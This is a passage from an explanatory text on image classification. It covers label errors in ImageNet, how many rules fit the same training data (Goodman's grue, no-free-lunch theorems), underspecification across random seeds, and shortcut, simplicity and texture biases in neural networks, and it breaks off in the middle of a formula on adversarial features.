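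*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports a search for outright label errors in ten well-known test sets. A program flagged examples whose label disagreed with a trained model's predictions, and five workers reviewed each flagged example (or a sample, in the two largest sets). A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. In ImageNet, the program flagged 5,440 of 50,000 pictures, and the workers rejected the label on 2,916, or 5.8% of the full set. The average error rate over the ten sets was 3.3%. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the examples the program didn't flag.

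In 1,428 of those 2,916 cases, most workers agreed that the program's suggested label was right and the given one wrong. In 597 most thought both labels applied, in 293 most thought neither did, and in 598 there was no majority. So only about half were mistakes in the ordinary sense, which someone could fix by replacing one label with another.

In the most thorough check so far, Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and went through all 50,000 pictures. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the thousand categories. A third of the pictures deserved more than one label.

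The share of pictures with several labels varies widely between projects. By Volkov and colleagues' count, it was 14.9% in an earlier relabelling by a team at Google and DeepMind, 21.6% in Tsipras and colleagues' and 33.3% in their own. The projects used nearly the same pictures but gave annotators different instructions. Volkov and colleagues first told their annotators to label every visible object. Annotators zoomed in on specks a few dozen pixels wide, which they could identify only from the surroundings, and the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team then asked for objects that stand out at first sight instead. Neither instruction is the correct reading of "what is in this picture?", and a learner trained on the results would get a different goal from each.

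Sometimes a photograph doesn't show enough to settle its label. One ImageNet photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper" until annotators traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled it as a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost identical to the viper to a non-expert. In other cases, the category itself is unclear. ImageNet's "tiger cat" category contained striped tabbies, oncillas (small wild cats from Latin America) and actual tigers. When a category's name didn't match its contents, Volkov and colleagues generally preferred to keep the pictures and revise the name, so the official meaning of such categories now depends partly on what search engines once returned.

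### Networks learn the labelling habits too

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) studies how these oddities affect a trained network. The team used a small group of networks to suggest labels for all 50,000 pictures and kept the original label wherever the networks all agreed with it. Five people then judged the suggestions for each of the remaining 24,889 pictures. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures and left 3,163 pictures with none.

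With these labels they could test whether networks had learned patterns specific to the original labelling procedure. A picture of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor and a keyboard, and ImageNet has categories for all three. A network that recognised every object in the picture, but had no information about which one the original label named, would have to pick one at random and would match the ImageNet label on about 30% of the "desktop computer" pictures. Two of the best networks of the time matched it on 71%.

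Naming the most prominent object probably doesn't fully explain how networks do this, because Tsipras and colleagues found that networks also beat random choice on pictures where people thought the label named something other than the main object. Their example is the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. People tend to regard the military uniform as the main object in these pictures, but networks still predict "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the networks have learned that helmet pictures often include a uniform, while uniform pictures seldom include the helmet. That makes "pickelhaube" a good guess at the ImageNet label, though an odd description of the photograph.

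Networks also learn plain errors. Northcutt and colleagues found that on the pictures with wrong labels, larger networks matched the wrong label more often than smaller ones, and the right label less often. Results on Volkov and colleagues' new labels also suggest this. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, beat OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 by 91.5% to 77.9% on pictures with a single correct label. On the subset where the old label was wrong, EVA-02 scored 35.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 46.1%. Those pictures may be harder, which could explain the lower scores but not why the order reversed.

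The loss compares the classifier's answer with the label. If a dog picture has the label "cat", a confident "dog" counts as a confident mistake, and training pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer.

### Would cleaner and larger data be enough?

Most of these problems look like the result of hurried work. Careful labelling and more pictures would largely solve one of them, label errors, in a task as simple as sorting dogs from cats. Northcutt and colleagues found only 54 errors among the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten everyday categories, including cats and dogs.

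Random labelling errors do little harm. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, loss is lowest when the classifier gives an obvious dog a 0.99 probability of being a dog instead of 1, and it still answers "dog". Systematic errors are worse. If the shelters had listed every Pomeranian as a cat, the classifier with the lowest loss would do the same, and a million more Pomeranians with the same label would only reinforce the mistake. Someone would have to notice and correct the labels.

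Missing kinds of picture are harder to fix. A programmer can add a third category for "neither" and fill it with wolves, sofas and stuffed toys, but only with things someone has thought of. Volkov and colleagues expected earlier studies of ImageNet's problems to let them write reliable guidelines in advance, but they had to revise the guidelines repeatedly because the annotators kept finding cases they didn't cover. They now argue that nobody can finish labelling on this scale in one pass. Careful people also miss things. When an AI model's answers differed from those of their trained annotators on a set of difficult pictures, the annotators accepted the model's answer about half the time.

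More pictures don't help determine how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. Someone who knows about kennels has to supply the shelter's factor of 10.

Accidental differences like the one in file size are the hardest to remove with these methods. Correcting labels doesn't remove them, since the labels may already be right. People cleaning the data can only remove the differences they have found, and removing one from the Asirra files left others. Collecting pictures from many sources should help more, because a difference caused by how one website handles its pictures may not appear on another. But collecting more from the same source leaves the difference in place. With all three million Petfinder pictures instead of 25,000, the learning program could work out more precisely which file size best separates dogs from cats.

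## Why many rules fit the same photographs

An accidental difference between the dog and cat pictures, like the one in file size, gives a learner a second way to get the labels right. Real photographs allow too many such ways to list, but they are easy to count in a simplified case.

### Four kinds of picture

Suppose pictures differ only in the animal's species and whether its fur is light or dark. That makes four kinds of picture: light dogs, dark dogs, light cats and dark cats. A rule answers "dog" or "cat" for each kind, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules.

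Now suppose the training pictures show only light dogs and dark cats, all with correct labels. A rule that fits them must answer "dog" for the light dogs and "cat" for the dark cats, but it can give either answer for the kinds that training left out. Four rules fit perfectly:

| Rule | Light dog | Dark cat | Dark dog | Light cat | Score on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By species | dog | cat | dog | cat | 100% |
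| By fur colour | dog | cat | cat | dog | 50% |
| "Cat" only for dark cats | dog | cat | dog | dog | 75% |
| "Dog" only for light dogs | dog | cat | cat | cat | 75% |

These rules give different answers only for a dark dog or a light cat. A million more pictures of light dogs and dark cats would therefore not distinguish between them. Neither would a held-out test, because it comes from the same source and also contains only light dogs and dark cats, so every rule in the table would score 100% on it.

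Someone who wanted to sort pets by fur colour could have used these same pictures and labels, since the names of the categories play no part in training. The labels are correct for either goal, so the ambiguity does not come from labelling mistakes.

Each kind of picture missing from training doubles the number of rules that fit. If there are $K$ kinds and training shows $m$ of them, the number is

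$$2^{K-m}$$

Two more yes-or-no properties, such as whether the animal is indoors and whether it wears a collar, bring the number of kinds to 16. If the training pictures cover half of them, $2^8 = 256$ rules fit. With 20 such properties there are more than a million kinds. The 25,000 training pictures in the Kaggle contest could cover at most 25,000 of those, so the number of fitting rules would have over 300,000 digits. The problem is worse for a classifier that reads pixels, because two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, so practically every new photograph is a kind that was not in the training set.

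Most of the rules that fit the training photographs are silly. One labels every training photograph correctly and everything else "cat". People dismiss such a rule without noticing, because they have preferences like those that help children learn words. Sorting by fur colour is harder to dismiss, because it is a sensible way to group pets.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about evidence in general in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first emerald dug up after that date would be green according to the first claim and blue according to the second.

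Which words look simple depends on the language a person starts with. "Grue" seems contrived to English speakers because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered this objection with a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would find "green" contrived, because they would have to define it as grue before the date and bleen after it.

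Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, read Goodman's riddle as a problem of describing induction, separate from the older problem of justifying it. Even if past patterns were guaranteed to continue, a learner would still need to know which patterns to project. Goodman's own solution was that some words are fit for prediction, or "projectable", and others aren't, largely because of how people have used them in the past.

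That might be enough to exclude "cat only for dark cats", which is a slightly grue-like category. It doesn't exclude fur colour, since "light" and "dark" are ordinary words with a long record of successful use. Goodman's point about languages makes the problem worse, because a program starts from brightness values. In that language, fur colour is nearly a basic word, while "dog" needs an enormous definition.

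### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

The no-free-lunch theorem, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, is a machine learning result similar in spirit. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain it with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, but the four kinds of pet picture work just as well.

Treat the four rules in the table as four possible truths about which labels are correct. A learner that has seen light dogs and dark cats settles on one of the four. Whichever it chooses, there is one possible truth on which it labels both of the missing kinds correctly, one on which it gets both wrong, and two on which it gets one right. Its average error on the missing kinds is therefore one half, the same as for a coin toss, and this holds for every learner. In general,

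$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim U}\big[L_{\text{unseen}}(A(S))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $S$ is the set of training examples, $A(S)$ is the rule that learner $A$ returns for them, and $L_{\text{unseen}}$ is the share of mistakes it makes on inputs outside $S$. The average runs over all possible correct labellings $f$, with equal weight on each.

Taken at face value, this is discouraging. Golle's five-part test was a form of cross-validation, which researchers often use to choose between learning methods. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) also considers "anti-cross-validation", which means running the same tests and choosing the method that did worst. By Wolpert's theorem, anti-cross-validation does just as well as cross-validation on average.

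The result assumes that there are two possible answers and that every mistake counts the same (the theorem can fail with some other ways of measuring error). It counts only mistakes on inputs outside the training set, which is reasonable for photographs because they hardly ever repeat exactly. It also assumes that the learner's choice depends only on the examples, and that every possible labelling of the inputs is equally likely to be correct.

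The bleak conclusion comes from the last of these. If all labellings are equally likely, then for any new picture $x$

$$P\big(f(x) = \text{dog} \mid S\big) = P\big(f(x) = \text{dog}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

however many examples $S$ contains. So the assumption already implies that examples carry no information about anything else. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. On the uniform assumption, it is just as likely to be green tomorrow. For pets, the assumption describes a world in which someone tossed a coin to label every possible photograph. If a photographer took two pictures of the same sleeping spaniel a second apart, the second would have a different label half the time.

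The accuracy of the early classifiers confirms that shelter staff did not label their animals at random. If they had, Golle's classifier would have been right on about 50% of the 10,000 pictures he tested it on, with a standard error of half a percentage point. It was right on 82.7%, roughly 65 standard errors higher.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that the theorems do not advocate treating all labellings as equally likely, and he doesn't dispute that some are likelier than others in the real world. He argues that a learner does well to the extent that its preferences match the problems it meets, and that knowing some labellings are likelier doesn't reveal which preferences will match. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because he has not justified giving every labelling equal weight. They keep a weaker claim that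 doesn't need this assumption: for any learner that uses only data, there is a problem on which it does badly and some other learner does well. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias, meaning something that makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the examples equally well.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) gives more reason for optimism about practice. It measures regularity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Nearly all possible labellings are so irregular that no program much shorter than the full list of labels could produce them. Most problems people care about are far more regular, and the paper argues that neural networks are well suited to such problems.

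This is probably right, and it removes nearly all of the silly rules, but it does not decide between species and fur colour. Both are regular ways of sorting pets, and if anything the program for fur colour would be shorter. The theorem also assumes that one labelling is correct, but here the correct labelling depends on what a person wanted. Someone who wanted light pets in one pile and dark pets in the other could have started with the same photographs.

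Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many learning methods need a person to supply a set of rules to choose from, as well as the examples. In the simple case, four of the 16 possible rules ignore fur colour: sorting by species, sorting by species with the names swapped, always "dog" and always "cat". Only the first fits light dogs and dark cats, so a learner restricted to these four would get the intended rule without seeing a dark dog. With real photographs, however, someone would have to say in terms of pixel values which rules ignore fur colour, and that requires much the same translation as "dog" does.

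### Adding dark dogs and light cats

Researchers have run this thought experiment with real photographs. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) sorted pictures from the Kaggle contest by fur colour for *Learning Not to Learn*. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) used them to build eleven training sets for *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*. The first set contained only light dogs and dark cats. In each later set, the share of dogs that were dark and the share of cats that were light rose by ten percentage points, so the last set contained only dark dogs and light cats.

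Every set had 2,469 pictures, so set size could not affect the results. On each set they trained ResNet-18, a standard neural network with 18 layers. They started from random weights rather than a network already trained on ImageNet, because ImageNet includes several thousand pictures of dogs. They also kept back a fifth of each of the four kinds of picture for a test without the artificial skew. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, first for ordinary training and then for a method that Reimers and colleagues designed to stop the network from using fur colour.

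| Dark dogs and light cats in training | Ordinary training | With their method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 86.3% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| 60% | 86.6% | 85.6% |
| 70% | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| 80% | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| 100% | 61.2% | 61.6% |

Even the best scores here are well below the contest winner's 98.9%, apparently mostly because the training sets were small and the networks were trained from scratch. Comparing the rows shows the effect of the skew. Accuracy was 23 percentage points lower with no dark dogs or light cats in training than with an even mix.

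The scores at the two ends are too high for a network that had learned only fur colour, which would get 50% on an evenly mixed test. (If the test was literally a fifth of each kind, about 60% of it would be light dogs and dark cats, because the collection has more of those. A pure fur-colour rule would then get about 60% in the top row and 40% in the bottom one.) A clearer, related result comes from *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which trained the same type of network on light dogs and dark cats. The network scored 95.0% on that colouring and 40.3% on dark dogs and light cats.

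A rule based only on species would have done about equally well on both sets of photographs, and one based only on fur colour would have scored zero on the reversed set. A network adds up contributions from many features to get its score, so it isn't limited to the four rules in the simple case. On a dark dog, the fur pushes the score towards "cat" and the shape of the head may push it towards "dog". In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the network gave the wrong answer on about 60% of such photographs.

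The largest gain in the table is between the first two rows, where swapping in counterexamples for one tenth of the 2,469 pictures, or about 247, raised accuracy by 17.3 points. The next 247 added 4.5 points, and the roughly 740 after that added 1.4 in total.

In the simple case, one dark dog labelled "dog" rules out sorting by fur colour and also "dog only for light dogs". One light cat labelled "cat" rules out "cat only for dark cats", which leaves only sorting by species. Two pictures would not be enough for a real network, which could memorise them as exceptions and keep using fur colour for the rest, but 247 different exceptions are harder to memorise.

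The loss points in the same direction. Consider a classifier that uses only fur colour, and let $r$ be the share of dark dogs and light cats in training. The lowest loss it can reach is

$$L_{\text{fur}} = -\big[(1-r)\ln(1-r) + r\ln r\big]$$

This loss is zero when $r$ is zero, so a network that relies on fur colour has nothing to gain from learning about ears. At 10% the loss is 0.33, at 20% it is 0.50, and at 50% it is 0.69, which is no better than guessing. Sorting by species could bring the loss to zero in every case. The penalty for relying on fur colour therefore reaches nearly half its maximum when only 10% of the photographs are counterexamples.

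Gradient descent amplifies the effect of pictures that a network gets wrong. Suppose a network relies on fur colour and gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 for any light animal. The difference between the probability and the label is 0.01 for a light dog and 0.99 for a light cat. So if a weight's input is similar for both pictures, one light cat changes that weight as much as 99 light dogs do.

All this is fairly encouraging. Dark dogs and light cats make up about 40% of Kim and colleagues' sorted pictures, and making a collection without them took deliberate effort. But Reimers and colleagues knew which counterexamples to add only because they had chosen the skew themselves, so their approach doesn't help with an unnoticed pattern like the one in file size.

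### Why the debiasing method failed at the extremes

Reimers and colleagues' method labels the fur in every training picture as light or dark, in addition to the dog or cat label, and adds a second penalty to the loss. This penalty is high if the values inside the network vary with fur colour among dogs or among cats, which encourages the network to treat light and dark animals of the same species alike.

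Earlier methods of this type penalised any link between the network's internal values and fur colour. That is too strict when the training set is skewed. If most dogs are light, a network that sorts perfectly by species will label light animals "dog" more often, so the penalty would push it away from the right answer. Penalising the link only within each species avoids this problem.

The improved version beat ordinary training on seven of the eight skewed sets between the extremes, but by at most 1.8 points, about a tenth of the gain from the first 247 counterexamples.

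At 0% it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and at 100% it made almost no difference. With 0% dark dogs, all the dogs in the training set are light. There are no dark dogs to compare them with, so the network's values can't vary with fur colour among dogs, and the new penalty is zero whatever rule it uses. The older penalty fares no better, because when every dog is light and every cat is dark, "depends on fur colour" and "depends on species" describe the same thing. As Reimers and colleagues put it, the two signals are indistinguishable. Telling the network which feature to ignore doesn't help if, in all the pictures it has, that feature coincides with the one it should use. (Some methods do better with entirely skewed training sets, by bringing in something from outside the labelled pictures. A later section covers them.)

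Reimers and colleagues also ran an experiment with artificial pictures, each a grid of eight by eight pixels showing either a cross or a square. In training, every cross was green and every square violet. The first version of the task was to sort by shape and the second was to sort by colour, but the training pictures fell into the same two groups either way. In the test pictures, shape and colour were independent.

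Ordinary training scored 81.9% when the goal was shape and 79.1% when it was colour, averaged over 100 runs each. No single network could do that well at both. One that sorts entirely by shape, for example, would get only 50% on colour. The networks trained for the two goals differed because Reimers and colleagues had tuned settings such as the learning rate (the step size in gradient descent) separately for each goal, using extra pictures in which shape and colour were independent. The training examples favoured neither goal, so the information about which one was wanted must have come from the tuning.

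### Networks that differ only in a random seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) studied how widely this happens in ordinary practice, when no one has arranged the data to cause it. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

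To find out, they trained groups of models with the same design and training data, changing only the random seed. The seed is the number a computer uses to generate the random starting weights and the order of the training pictures. Its value is arbitrary, so if it affects how a model behaves on some kind of picture, the designers have not determined that behaviour, whatever they intended.

One group consisted of 50 copies of ResNet-50, a larger relative of the network in the fur-colour experiment, all trained on ImageNet. All 50 performed practically the same on ImageNet's standard test. The team then gave them stress tests, which use pictures that differ from the training data in a known way, in this case ImageNet pictures that had been pixelated, blurred, brightened or given a different contrast. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*,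 report that accuracy on some of these tests varied between copies by orders of magnitude more than on the standard test. Doing well on one stress test was also a poor guide to doing well on another, so a designer could not have picked out a single best copy.

The effect persisted with more data. The team repeated the experiment with a larger model, trained first on 300 million pictures and then on the task itself. Changing the seed only in the second round of training produced a similar pattern.

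The same thing happened with medical pictures. Models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina performed similarly on the usual test, but their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. Models that recognise skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy for particular skin types depended on the seed. For models that predict kidney injury from hospital records instead of pictures, the seed affected how much they relied on signs of how the hospital was running and how much on the patient's body.

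*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that adjust a trained network while it is in use. These methods have no labels for the new pictures, so they make the network's answers more confident by reducing their entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. Five runs on heavily blurred ImageNet pictures, differing only in random seed, ended with nearly identical entropy, from 0.241 to 0.249. Their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy got only 34.6%. This was a demanding test without labels, so ordinary training should usually leave less room for variation. Still, the result shows that the quantity training minimizes can be a poor guide to the rule it produces.

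Underspecification differs from having examples that favour the wrong rule. If every Pomeranian in the training set is labelled "cat", calling a Pomeranian a cat lowers the loss, so training should push the model towards that mistake whatever the random seed. If the training set contains no dark dogs, the loss does not favour either answer for a dark dog.

Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule. In the fur-colour experiment, the three runs with no counterexamples had similar overall accuracy, with a standard error of only 0.4 points, yet all of them must have done badly. Comparing seeds can show that a training procedure is underspecified, but it will miss any shortcut learned in every run.

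These results imply that a set of labelled photographs, however large and carefully labelled, leaves open how to sort the kinds of picture it lacks. A trained classifier still labels every such picture, so something other than the examples must determine which label it assigns. The results don't show that a network will learn the wrong rule, or that the difference between rules will matter. Many of the rules that fit a training set disagree only about pictures that nobody will ever take. If only 2% of the pets that arrive at a shelter are dark dogs or light cats, a classifier that sorts by fur colour will still be right 98% of the time.

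## Which rule training picks

If a classifier is trained only on light dogs and dark cats, how it labels a dark dog depends on its inductive bias, which is its preference for some rules over others. Engineers rarely write these preferences down. They mostly result from choices engineers make for other reasons, such as the network's architecture, its initial weights and the size of each training step.

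### Where the preferences come from

Which rule training picks depends partly on the network's architecture, the plan that determines which numbers feed into which sums. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network was fully connected, meaning it had a separate weight for every pixel, and it learned to tell the shapes apart by location. When the team moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance.

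A convolutional network, the type behind most of the classifiers described so far, applies the same small set of weights at every position, so a star produces much the same values wherever it appears. Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the network from relying on location, even with the same pictures and labels.

Vision transformers, a newer design, cut a picture into patches and learn which patches to combine. According to *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), they have weaker built-in preferences than convolutional networks and need more data.

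The random starting parameters matter too, as the experiments with different seeds showed. Gradient descent then changes them in small steps, which favours rules it can reach quickly. Ye and colleagues report that larger steps tend to favour simple patterns that many examples share, while smaller ones make it easier to learn complicated patterns and to memorise.

Earlier training also affects which rule a network learns. OverFeat could recognize an Egyptian cat before it had seen any labels from the Kaggle contest, so it could learn a rule based on species more easily than a network that starts from random weights.

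### Why the easy feature wins

Fur colour is an easy feature because it shifts thousands of pixel values in the same direction. Head shape takes several layers of arithmetic to extract, so at first a network registers it only faintly. A toy classifier with two inputs shows what follows from this:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Let $x_1$ be 1 for light fur and −1 for dark fur. Let $x_2$ be 0.2 for a dog's head and −0.2 for a cat's, using smaller numbers because head shape is the fainter signal. Every training picture shows a light dog or a dark cat, so either feature alone could sort them perfectly. As before, each picture's slope for a weight is the probability minus the label, multiplied by that weight's input.

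Both weights start at zero, so $p$ is 0.5 for every picture. For both a light dog and a dark cat, the slopes are −0.5 for the fur weight and −0.1 for the head weight, so the fur weight grows five times as fast.

With a step length of 1, the fur weight reaches 4 after about 60 steps, and the head weight reaches 0.8. The classifier now gives a light dog a 0.985 probability of being a dog, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.015. The slope for the head weight has shrunk to −0.003. If the classifier used only the head, with the same weight of 0.8, it would give the dog a probability of 0.54, and the slope would be −0.092, 30 times as steep.

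Training on head shape alone would have brought the loss equally low in about 1,700 steps, with a final weight near 21. But fur colour lowers the loss sooner, and after that almost no error remains to increase the head-shape weight. When the classifier is first given a dark dog, the score is −4 + 0.16 = −3.84, and it answers "cat" with 98% confidence.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that, in a simplified kind of network with two overlapping features, strengthening the dominant feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. It also gives an example with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical directions. A slight shift of the points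 opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then used only the horizontal direction. Neither longer training nor several standard adjustments restored the curved boundary.

Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature still predicts the label when the classifier is in use, leaving the weaker features unlearned keeps the network from fitting coincidences in the training set.

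### Digits stacked on vehicles

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules. Earlier researchers had mostly used it to explain why networks do well on new examples. Its extent is hard to measure in photographs, because nobody can list all the features in them. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data whose features they could list.

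In one of Shah and colleagues' datasets, each example was a list of 50 numbers belonging to one of two classes. A single cut-off on the first number separated the classes, because it lay between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other. Each of the other 49 numbers also determined the class perfectly, but the classes alternated in five bands along its range, so a rule based on it needed four cut-offs. Shah and colleagues counted a feature as simpler if a rule based on it needed fewer cut-offs.

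To test whether a trained network used a number, the researchers shuffled that number's values among the examples so that it no longer carried any information about the class. Shuffling the first number reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the others had no effect, whether there were 49 or 249 of them. But when the researchers removed the first number before training, networks of the same kind learned to use the others and classified every example correctly.

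In a version of the test with pictures, each image had a handwritten digit on top and a small photograph underneath. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, learned to use only the digit. When one of the four was trained on the vehicle photographs alone, it told cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

A preference for simple features does no harm on a held-out test if all the features predict the class equally well, so Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less predictive. In a tenth of the examples, they made the first number unrelated to the class, which limited any rule based on it alone to 95% accuracy. A rule based on any one of the complex numbers could still reach 100%. Over a range of network sizes and training settings, the networks relied on the first number alone and scored about 95% on the test.

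These data are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such studies rely on artificial data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. The same tendency seems milder in real photographs, since Lee and colleagues' network did not rely on fur colour alone.

### A cat with elephant skin

Texture may be another easy feature to learn, because a small patch of fur is enough to show it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on pictures whose shape and texture disagree. The pictures were made with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, one of the networks tested, gave the original cat photograph a 71.1%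 probability of being a tabby, but its top answer for the repainted version was "Indian elephant", with 63.9%.

The full set had 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and three other networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

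Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. The architecture was the same, so it can't have forced the original network to rely on texture.

The team also tried networks that could use only patches of nine by nine pixels, too small to contain an outline. On ordinary ImageNet, such a network had the correct label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of pictures, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. On the repainted version, the patch network scored 10.0%. Training on ordinary ImageNet therefore puts little pressure on a network to learn what a whole animal looks like.

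The texture account became standard, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute it. They have three complaints about the repainted pictures:

- The borrowed "texture" also carried colour and bits of outline.
- It filled the background as well as the object, so there was simply more of it.
- The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

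They add that a feature can win a contest because it is conspicuous, even if a network depends on something else in ordinary pictures.

They instead weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. A coarse grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, and a finer one also breaks up parts such as ears. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the untouched ones.

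| Viewer | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on the 36 squares. A network that relied on texture alone should have lost much less, since each square still contains plenty of fur. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, meaning the form of parts. Modern training, with longer schedules and more varied alterations of the pictures, more than doubled the share of accuracy the network kept. CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with text, had the results closest to people's.

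Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this test has weaknesses too. Shuffling the squares creates hard edges between them that ordinary photographs don't have, and smoothing leaves some texture behind. Some modern training methods blank out parts of pictures, so part of their advantage may come from practice with damaged pictures.

A third team, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), criticised both in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They found that people often disagreed about what the textures in the repainted pictures were. They also object to reporting only a ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. On their new set, which shows shape and texture in separate pictures, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, practically even, compared with 0.77 on the old one. But they chose categories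 that have a distinctive shape, such as clocks, or a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, so the even score is weak evidence about cats, which have both.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues' definition of texture includes small repeated shapes, so a crowd of bottles counts as a texture. Burgert and colleagues would call some of this texture local shape. Both sets of results suggest that the older networks relied much more than people do on small pieces of the picture. The claim that convolutional networks must prefer texture looks wrong, and Geirhos and colleagues' own retrained network was already evidence against it.

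The preference also depends on the subject matter. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on different kinds of picture, the performance of networks for everyday photographs dropped most when shape was removed. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

### Patterns people cannot see

People can notice fur colour and texture, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also learn from patterns people can't see. An adversarial example is a picture with changes too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a network give the wrong answer. Many researchers had treated these examples as glitches.

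Ilyas and colleagues used them to build a training set from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten everyday categories. For each photograph, they picked another category at random and adjusted the pixels slightly until a trained network classified it as that category. They then stored the altered picture with the new label, so a photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat". To a person, the pictures look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

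If the adjustments were glitches, a new network trained on this set should have learned nothing useful. But it got 63.3% right on unaltered test pictures with their proper labels, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained the ordinary way.

In a second version, the new label depended on the old one, so that all the dogs might become "cat" and all the cats "ship". The visible features then predicted the training labels perfectly, but a network that relied on them would get the test pictures wrong. The trained network still got 43.7% of the test pictures right, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible patterns, even though the visible features were enough to predict the training labels.

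The explanation is that these patterns really do go with the categories in ordinary photographs. Write the labels as +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", and let $f(x)$ be the value of some feature in picture $x$, scaled so that its average is zero. Ilyas and colleagues call the feature useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

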